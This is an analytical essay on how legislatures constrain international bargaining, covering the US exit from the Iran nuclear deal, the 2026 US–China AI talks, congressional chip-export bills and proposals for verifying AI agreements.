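His proposal also assumes that Obama could have negotiated an agreement the Senate would approve. To reach 67 votes, Obama would have had to win over 25 senators who opposed the actual agreement. Most opponents wanted Iran to give up much more, and some wanted it to end enrichment, which Iran would not accept. In 2015, the United States probably had to choose between a weakly protected agreement and no agreement.

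Sherman recalled that Iranian negotiators occasionally asked what would happen if a Republican won the 2016 election. She replied by asking what would happen if hard-liners returned to power in Iran, which usually ended the conversation. She later admitted that she had expected Iranian violations to be the greater threat to the agreement.

The Iranians protected themselves a little by obtaining early legal commitments on sanctions and keeping the ability to rebuild their enrichment programme. Neither would compensate them for the business they would lose if sanctions came back. They may have underestimated that risk, or thought the economic relief was worth having for as long as it lasted.

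### The price of leaving

In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, far above the agreement's limit of 3.67 percent. The law also required the government to end the additional inspections it had accepted in 2015 unless it obtained relief from oil and banking sanctions within two months. Rouhani opposed the law, which restricted his options just before Joe Biden took office with a promise to rejoin the agreement.

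The law resembles Schelling's example of a statute that fixes a negotiator's position. It was public, and Rouhani could not repeal it himself. But if Larijani had described the system correctly in 2015, parliament could hardly have kept such a law in force against Khamenei's wishes, so foreign governments could reasonably treat it as Khamenei's policy. Iran also applied the law flexibly. In February 2021 it stopped the additional inspections but let the IAEA continue some monitoring under a temporary arrangement.

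When American and Iranian diplomats held indirect talks in 2021 and 2022 about restoring the agreement, Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. The Biden administration answered that no president could bind a successor. In April 2022 Iranian legislators asked for guarantees approved by Congress, which Biden was no more likely than Obama to obtain. The senators had said in 2015 that a lasting agreement required congressional approval, and Zarif had dismissed their argument as propaganda.

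Iran also raised the idea that the United States should pay compensation if it withdrew. Biden's negotiators rejected this, and Iran considered it again in 2025 in talks with the second Trump administration, according to Kurdistan24's *Elevator Diplomacy*.

A promise of compensation if the United States withdraws could make an agreement more attractive to Iran. Suppose a lasting agreement is worth 100 points to Iran, and an abandoned one leaves it 20 points worse off than if it had never signed. If Iran sees a 10 percent chance of withdrawal, signing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88. If the chance is 50 percent, signing is worth only 40, but a promise of 60 points in compensation would raise that to 70. The promise would also make withdrawal more expensive, much as the bet in Schelling's house sale made it costly for the buyer to pay more. But that bet was enforceable, whereas a president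 willing to break the agreement might also refuse to pay the compensation.

Iran's demand for guarantees was one result of the US withdrawal in 2018, but it does not explain why the talks failed. The two governments also disagreed about American sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards and an IAEA investigation into undeclared nuclear material. Iran had meanwhile gained more advanced centrifuges and a larger uranium stockpile, which gave it less reason to settle.

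By late 2026 the dispute was about much more than guarantees. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that a ceasefire followed in April and that a memorandum ending the war followed in June. The United States and Iran then missed an August deadline for a final nuclear agreement.

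In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had taken part in the talks, to focus on domestic issues. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Iran still has enriched uranium and that the IAEA has asked for urgent access to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store some of the uranium. In early December Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States but was willing to negotiate if the Americans were sincere.

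### Did the withdrawal damage trust in American promises?

Sherman wrote in 2018 that Trump had shaken the world's faith in American commitments to multilateral diplomacy. Iran is a poor test of that claim because its leaders distrusted the United States long before Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. American and British agents helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammed Mossadegh in 1953, and Hurst finds that this history made Iranians deeply suspicious of American intentions. In March 2015, three years before the withdrawal, Khamenei accused the Americans of "deceit and backstabbing". Sherman herself said in Harvard Kennedy School's *High Stakes Negotiation and Authentic Leadership* that the two countries' history left no real basis for trust.

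The withdrawal nevertheless seems to have changed Iran's behaviour. In 2015 Iranian negotiators asked about the next US president and accepted an evasive answer, but in 2021 and 2022 they made a guarantee against another withdrawal one of their main demands. Older grievances cannot easily explain that change, because Iran already had them in 2015. The hard-liners who replaced Rouhani's government in August 2021 might have bargained harder anyway, but the withdrawal gave them a powerful argument for doing so. After 2025, the effect of the broken agreement is almost impossible to separate from that of two wars.

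There is little evidence of wider damage. Kim Jong Un of North Korea met Trump five weeks after the withdrawal, although he gave up little by meeting and they never reached a detailed nuclear agreement. Russia agreed in 2021 to extend New START, a treaty the Senate had approved. Other governments may have concluded only that an American promise is less reliable when it depends on one president, rather than coming to distrust American promises in general. Even Iran signed the June 2026 memorandum with the president who had abandoned the earlier agreement, though after months of war it had few other ways to end the fighting.

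## Congress and the American–Chinese talks on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Nothing they announced needed a vote in either country's legislature, but a more demanding agreement, such as one that opened private data centres to foreign inspectors, would probably need one.

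Congress was meanwhile working on a bill to restrict exports of advanced computer chips to China. Xi wanted fewer restrictions, so the bill is a good test of whether Congress limits what an American president can offer him.

### How the United States could accept an agreement

An American president can commit the country in four ways, and the choice decides which legislators get a vote.

| Route | Votes needed in Congress | Legally binding between the governments? |
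|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes |
| Executive agreement | None | Yes |
| Political commitment | None | No |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get approved because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats when the current Congress opened in January 2025, so a Republican president with his whole party behind him needed 14 more votes. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, and a treaty signed in 2027 would need support from both, whichever party gained seats in the November 2026 elections.

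Presidents often ask both houses to approve trade agreements as ordinary legislation, and Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles in the same way. This requires the House's approval, but fewer Senate votes than a treaty. A text with 62 supporters in the Senate could pass as legislation but fail as a treaty. Submitting an agreement as legislation can therefore enlarge the American win-set without changing the text.

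A president can make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a law that Congress has already passed. The administration only has to send Congress the text afterwards. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, and Barack Obama relied on one in 2015 because he could not get 67 Senate votes for the Iran nuclear agreement.

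The president usually chooses how the United States enters an international agreement, but a 1961 arms control law limits that choice. It bars the government from taking on an obligation to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from Congress. The law would probably cover a binding cap on AI-guided weapons, but it might not cover a political commitment to the same cap, because that commitment would not be legally binding.

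### Which promises need a law or money

Carrying out an agreement, like approving it, can depend on Congress. A president can give orders to diplomats, soldiers and export officials, but has much less power over the private companies that build and run the most advanced American AI systems.

| American promise | Could the president keep it without Congress? |
|---|---|
| Tell China about serious AI incidents | Yes, if the government knows about them |
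| Keep a human in charge of major military operations | Yes, by ordering the armed forces to do so |
| Allow sales of better chips to China | Yes in early December 2026, but the pending defence bill would forbid sales of the best ones |
| Make companies submit new models for testing | Probably not without a new law |
| Admit foreign inspectors to private data centres | Probably not without a new law |
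| Help pay for an international inspection agency | No, unless Congress has provided the money |

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would supply some of the missing authority. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Without such a federal law, the government could promise to tell China about AI incidents, but it would depend on state laws and the companies' goodwill to hear about them.

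The companies have made some promises voluntarily. On September 29 Trump and a group of technology executives signed a joint statement that made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It listed specific steps and added that "over time, it may make sense to codify" them. An American negotiator could describe these steps to China, but could not guarantee that companies would keep taking them.

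A president could also stretch existing powers. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report on their largest models. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. A promise to China that rested on similar powers could be revoked just as quickly. Companies would also probably go to court to challenge anything as drastic as a limit on training new models.

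The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspecting private sites because it lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry out the inspections until October 1998. That law narrowed the agreement by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barring inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI agreement with similar inspections would also need a law to carry them out, which the House as well as the Senate would have to pass.

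### Approval in China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. If it approves a treaty, the president formally ratifies it.

A 1990 law lists the agreements that must go to the committee. They include treaties on peace, borders and extradition, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties make subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the others. An AI agreement would therefore reach the legislature if it required a change in Chinese law or if the negotiators wrote a ratification clause into it. China could thus add a formal ratification step without any real risk of rejection.

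The leadership of the Communist Party makes the real decision. The party's highest body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which Xi heads as general secretary. He also commands the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, so the legislature would hardly be an independent check on an agreement Xi made.

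Foreign diplomats can see much more of the American ratification process than of the Chinese one. Both countries signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996. When the Senate rejected it, diplomats could read the speeches and count the votes. The Chinese government sent the treaty to its legislature, which has never ratified it. Diplomats cannot tell from this whether Chinese legislators objected, though the leadership much more likely preferred to wait.

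Xi also conducts the most important talks with Trump personally, which makes it awkward for him to claim that someone at home would reject a deal. He may still have to consider what his generals, security agencies and technology companies will tolerate. Khrushchev and Brezhnev both faced similar pressure. But American officials would find such limits hard to verify and would have reason to suspect that Xi was exaggerating them.

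### The summit in Washington

On July 21, Reuters reported the plan for an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump's administration wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 other countries. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks, and thought this would only push Chinese firms to become more self-sufficient.

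Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's visit. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that China's commerce ministry called this meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. But American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

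Trump showed little public interest in restrictions. On September 22, two days before the summit talks opened, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning the talks opened, he wrote that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China agreed, and that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

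The White House published its account late the following night as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main points: the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and would establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both would also use Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

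The incident channel was the most practical result, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel can still be useful, because governments already in contact can clear up a misunderstanding faster. Neither government had yet promised to reveal anything it might want to hide, so legislators had little to object to.

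### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant.

The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding.

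China's account was more general. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), quotes it as calling for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in September. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

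| 2026 | What American officials said | What Chinese officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before the summit, September | The United States proposed notifying each other of incidents | The countries had held their first AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 24 | The countries would have a regular dialogue and an incident channel | AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Both leaders wanted guardrails and human involvement in major military operations | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

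The two versions of the Shenzhen meeting are compatible, but the American one is more precise. If Chinese officers later used an autonomous system in a way Bessent thought was forbidden, Xi could say that he had agreed only to a general principle. A written text would reduce this danger. Senators could also read it and might demand a vote on it.

Trump can carry out his side of these understandings by giving orders, which his successor can change. The American military could still matter as an informal ratifier. But Congress had no formal part in the talks, and Trump's dislike of AI regulation probably did more to make the results cautious than anything senators might have done.

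### Senators who asked for an agreement

Some members of Congress wanted Trump to go further. On September 23, Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues wrote to him about the summit, urging him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced AI models. The committee's Democratic press release, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, includes much of the letter.

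The senators named four subjects for the talks:

- standards for developing and testing models
- oversight and monitoring of models
- human control over autonomous systems
- technical means of verifying that both countries were keeping to the agreement

The White House fact sheet of September 26 reported no agreement on any of them. The Shenzhen understanding later touched on the third, at least for weapons. Verification went furthest beyond what Trump had discussed in public. It is also the most likely to need a law, because companies own most of the computers that would be checked.

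Seventeen senators are half the number needed to block a treaty and 50 short of the number needed to approve one, and these 17 made no promise about how they would vote. Soviet leaders learned more from the 1963 Senate resolution on a partial test ban, because a critic of the full ban had sponsored it. Support from known sceptics is better evidence of a treaty's chances than support from senators who already want one.

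Still, the letter makes it harder for Americans to tell Chinese diplomats that Congress would reject any AI agreement with China, because the diplomats could point to 17 senators who asked for one in writing.

Other senators wanted stricter rules at home. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued in September for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Warner said he had not talked to any member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. But when he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

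A single objection can stop a bill under that procedure, so the episode does not show how a vote would have gone. Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to the growing number of different state laws. He also described AI as a race with China, which a Chinese official might take to mean that he would oppose any limit on American companies. Yet he was drafting his own bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

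### Chip controls in the defence bill

In the argument over chips, by contrast, many members of both parties wanted to stop the president from making a particular concession. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI, and the American company Nvidia is the most important designer of these chips. The Commerce Department decides which chips China may buy by granting or refusing export licences.

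Trump's administration had used this freedom both to loosen and to tighten chip controls. It allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell some chips in China, and in May 2026 it granted licences for the H200, an older Nvidia processor. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit.

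Three bills would replace some of this freedom with fixed rules. Faisal (2026) describes them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

| Bill | Leading senator | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks | No sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips |
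| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Limits on selling and servicing chip-making machines, with 150 days for allied countries to adopt similar controls |

All three senators are Republicans, and Cotton organised the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders. The bills also have strong Democratic support. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed all three, and Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, helped introduce the MATCH Act. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill in March by 42 votes to none.

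Supporters attached the measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, a military policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. This improves their chances, because few legislators want to be blamed for defeating the whole package, but it also ties them to disputes unrelated to chips. The House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because they opposed the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. Trump had also said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a law on voter identification.

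On September 23, as Xi arrived in Washington, Schumer and Warren held a news conference to press for a vote. Schumer told Trump to "draw a hard line" and accused him of negotiating away American export controls. Warren argued that Congress should set the policy by law so that Trump could not settle it in talks with China with technology executives at the table.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal called him the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and expected the defence package within days. Scott then opened a hearing at which Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China. Senators of both parties questioned Huang harshly, and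 *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that they wanted to hear from members of Trump's cabinet next.

But the lawmakers were not ready to go ahead without Trump. The Washington Sun headlined its story that day *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). They had reason to be cautious, because in 2025 Nvidia lobbied against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, and with White House support got it removed from that year's defence bill. Banks reminded Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million opposing it.

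### The reasons officials gave

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line". He could instead have blamed Congress by saying that it was about to forbid anything better. By crediting Trump, he presented the limit as a choice that the president could change.

Bessent's audience may explain this. Senators had accused Trump of weakness, so Bessent had good reason to make the president look tough on American television. He might well have talked about Congress privately with He Lifeng. The interview is evidence of how he wanted Americans to see the policy, but only weak evidence of what he told the Chinese.

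The White House took a similar approach in September, when a spokesman, Kush Desai, answered Schumer by claiming that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Desai was defending the administration against Congress, so he was unlikely to describe Congress as the reason for the controls.

When legislators moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chinese government had warned in a statement quoted by Roll Call that this kind of legislation would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". It evidently took the bills seriously, but its protest was about the damage they would do and did not indicate that China would offer more in the AI talks because Congress was being difficult.

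The bills are a weaker constraint than they look, because other governments and companies can still press Congress to loosen them. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. The sponsors later softened the rules on servicing, so that companies like ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. American technology firms warned congressional leaders that Cotton's bill would damage American diplomacy by making foreigners distrust American products.

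### How much Congress limits the president

Under the laws in force in early December, Trump could still allow better chips into China by having the Commerce Department issue licences. Members of Congress would be furious, but they would have to pass a law to stop him.

The defence bill would change that by banning Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, with no exceptions by licence. Xi could verify the ban by reading the law. It would tie Trump's hands in Schelling's sense, most firmly early on. If the ban began at the end of 2026 and lasted only the minimum time, it would expire in mid-2028, while Trump was still president. Xi could wait for that more easily than for a permanent change in American law, especially if Chinese chips improved in the meantime.

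The 30-day review of other licences would be a much weaker limit. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overturn this kind of executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Trump's veto would then stand if 34 senators supported him, as Obama's would have over Iran in 2015. The MATCH Act's servicing rules also leave the final decision to American officials, who could grant permission as part of a deal.

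Even the Blackwell ban may not take away anything that Trump was planning to offer. Bessent said Trump was already refusing to sell China chips better than the H200. China was also buying few H200s. Nvidia reported that these sales made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, and Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips. If he was right, China wanted access to chips better than the H200 or the freedom to buy manufacturing equipment, and the three bills would restrict both.

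It is harder to judge how Congress would act against Trump's wishes. A unanimous committee vote and support from senior senators in both parties are good evidence that many legislators dislike selling advanced chips to China, but the removal of the Gain AI Act in 2025 is equally strong evidence that they may give way when the White House asks. Speaker Mike Johnson also deferred to Trump on AI safety. After a lunch with Trump and technology executives on September 29, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation.

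Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and both houses of Congress overrode him within ten days. An override requires two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The House bill received 216 votes in July 2026, 74 short of that threshold, although most of the opponents were protesting against the Iran war and might have voted differently on chips alone. Nobody outside Congress can safely assume that the chip measures would survive a veto.

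If the lawmakers instead wait for Trump's approval and get it, he will have helped create the constraint, as Richard Nixon did when he supported Henry Jackson's amendment in 1972. It would still bind Trump, since he would need a new law to escape it. But Xi would know that Trump had accepted it, and might reasonably think Trump could persuade Congress to repeal it.

There is no comparable evidence that Congress would block an agreement on AI safety. Members have voted on chips, but on safety they have only written letters, introduced bills and made speeches. A member's position on chips also does not reliably predict their position on safety. Warren and Schumer wanted tougher chip controls, and so did Republicans who favoured very different rules for American AI companies. Some of these members might support an agreement that required testing in both countries, but they might oppose it if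 it also gave China better chips.

The details of any package therefore matter. Chips are the kind of issue where a hard-line ratifier helps the negotiator in Humphreys's model, because Xi wants more access and Congress wants less. Human control of weapons is not, because both leaders say they already want it and no group in Congress has organised against it. An American negotiator who cited Congress on chips could point to bills and a committee vote, but one who made the same argument about military AI would have little more than his own word to support it.

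Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Congress might have passed the defence bill by then, or might still be waiting for Trump to decide whether to sign it.

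## Whether AI negotiators could use a legislature as leverage

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little that a legislature could reject. Besides the AI incident channel, they had promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers have drafted much more ambitious rules for inspecting data centres, tracking chips and limiting the most powerful models. Chips were the only one of these subjects the two governments had openly argued about, so the bargaining described here is hypothetical.

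A legislature's likely refusal helps a negotiator most when it is real and the other side can see it. It also helps more when the other side is able to concede, faces weaker constraints of its own, and would suffer more if the talks failed. The table applies these conditions to an American negotiator who cites Congress to China.

| Possible term | What the American could say | Could China check? | Could China concede? | Who would lose more from delay? |
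|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Congress would have to pass a law and might refuse | Only partly, since Congress has not voted on it | Yes, on methods more easily than on access | Probably both |
| Relief from chip export controls | Congress wants to forbid sales of the best chips | Yes, by reading the bills | Yes, by accepting checks on how it uses the chips | China at first, but less as its own chips improve |
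| Shared limit on model capability | The Senate would demand proof that China was complying | Hardly | Yes, if it thinks it is behind | The country that is behind, or both if the danger is great |

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors would have to check the computing that each country declared and look for chips it had not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Developers would report which models, data and code they had used, and inspectors would confirm the reports without learning enough to copy a model. Governments would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find hidden sites, with satellite images as a supplement.

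Some of these methods are ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable now, although they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that two governments could start jointly monitoring everything that enters and leaves a data centre in under two years. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras to make sure nobody moved or altered the chips. Checking what the chips are computing is much harder. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

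An American negotiator could use Congress in two ways. He could say that Congress would never let Chinese inspectors walk around an American company's data centre, and offer monitoring at the gates instead. Or he could say that the Senate would never approve an agreement without surprise visits to Chinese data centres. Both statements might be true, but they work against each other, because China would expect any inspections to apply equally to both countries.

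China would also struggle to check either statement. Congress has not voted on foreign inspectors, and the 17 senators who asked Trump for verification did not say how much they would accept at home. The research offers little help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. But it assesses only their technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which legislators would be most likely to raise.

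The United States and China would have more to trade than Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1963, when the argument narrowed to the number of inspections. China might accept cameras and gate monitoring if the United States asked for fewer surprise visits. The Senate might approve such a package if it cared about catching violations, but would not if it simply wanted a high number of visits.

### Relief from chip export controls

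China already wants better chips, and Congress is visibly trying to stop it from getting them. The United States could offer to allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but only to Chinese data centres that accepted tracking and inspection, and say that Congress would tolerate nothing looser. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar exchange. If governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more.

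Chinese officials could judge the claim about Congress for themselves. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on December 3 and also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Trump, however, publicly supported Huang. This disagreement makes it unlikely that Trump invented the senators' opposition, but it also gives China reason to hope that he will weaken the bills.

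The Blackwell ban in the defence bill would be too rigid for this bargain, because for at least 18 months an American negotiator would have no Blackwell chips to offer in exchange for inspections. Congress could instead write a condition into the law, allowing sales once inspectors could verify how the chips were used. The negotiator would then be in the position Putnam recommended, in which one deal is sure to pass and any looser deal is sure to fail.

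Congress set a condition of this kind in the Trade Act of 1974. An amendment by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, meant mainly to help Soviet Jews, denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. The condition was public and easy to check. But in January 1975 the Soviet government rejected it as interference in its internal affairs and abandoned a trade agreement it had signed in 1972. Jewish emigration, which had already begun to fall, fell further that year.

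China might react the same way to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American legislators' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Faisal has since reported that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for American government audits. Chinese leaders would probably find tracking easier to accept if a joint body ran it.

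Delay would hurt China first, because its developers would have to train models on weaker chips. But the American offer would lose value as Chinese chips improved. American companies would lose business too. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### A shared limit on model capability

The most ambitious proposals would stop both countries from building models above a certain level of capability. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so these proposals usually limit the computing power developers can use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services under supervision. Operators would declare how they were using their chips. Supervisors could also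 slow the connections between chips, which would make a prohibited training run harder without stopping permitted uses.

American legislators often object that strict AI rules would help China catch up or pull ahead. Baker and colleagues quote one who feared "ceding ground to China", and they think Chinese officials retreated from stricter rules for a similar reason. A limit on both countries would partly answer this objection, so a senator who opposed a domestic limit might support a joint one. An American negotiator could then say that the Senate would approve a limit only if inspectors could prove that China was complying. This claim is plausible, but China could not confirm it from any vote or bill.

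Whether negotiators could use a legislature as leverage depends largely on how dangerous the legislators think AI is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the signatories would regard the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. A president might believe this while most senators did not.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model to ask whether the leading country would join an agreement. It finds that joining can still make sense for a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the race. A simplified version, with numbers that are not the paper's, shows where a legislature could matter. Let an equal agreement be worth 1 to each country and winning the race 1.5, and let losing or a catastrophe be worth nothing. If the leader thinks that a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in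 catastrophe, racing is worth:

0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96

The leader therefore prefers the agreement. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, and the leader prefers to race.

Suppose the president believes the 20 percent figure and the Senate believes the 10 percent one. The president would sign an equal agreement, but the Senate would reject it. He can truthfully tell the other country that he needs terms worth at least 1.08. The other country can expect only 0.24 to 0.27 from a race, so it could concede a lot and still do better than racing. The paper suggests that a country in this position could offer concessions to bring the leader in.

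The tactic would fail if China also thought it was ahead. If each country's ratifiers believed their side had an 80 percent chance of winning and that the risk of catastrophe was 10 percent, both would demand more than an equal agreement could give. Chinese commentators already say their country is catching up, so an American whose argument relied on a US lead might not convince them.

### Could China answer in kind?

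Xi Jinping could hardly claim that China's legislature might overrule him, but his diplomats could cite public anger. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that nationalist protests let authoritarian leaders show foreigners that they are vulnerable at home. Such protests are politically damaging to suppress and can turn against the government. A government that allows them therefore makes compromise riskier for itself, which makes its refusal to concede more credible. Suppressing them can reassure the other side, because the government accepts political damage to stay free to compromise.

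Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States said it had hit the building by mistake. The Chinese authorities allowed large anti-American demonstrations. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. This time the authorities prevented protests.

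Weiss used Chinese government deliberations, press reports, memoirs and her own interviews, according to *Summary of “Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China”*, a student's account of the article. She concluded that the government's decision to allow or suppress protests significantly affected how foreign observers understood each crisis. In her later book, she found that the government's response to anti-Japanese protests varied similarly. It tolerated them in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996 (NCUSCR, 2014).

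Many people doubt that such protests constrain Chinese leaders. The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014) describes a common belief that the Communist Party can pick up or discard nationalism "at will", though the interviewer considers this an oversimplification. Gary King and colleagues studied nationalist posts that the government paid people to write online. According to *Research Portfolio Post #6*, which compares their work with Weiss's, they interpret the posts mainly as cheerleading meant to distract people from more divisive subjects. If the government writes the nationalist comments itself, foreign diplomats have little reason to treat them as a limit on what it can accept.

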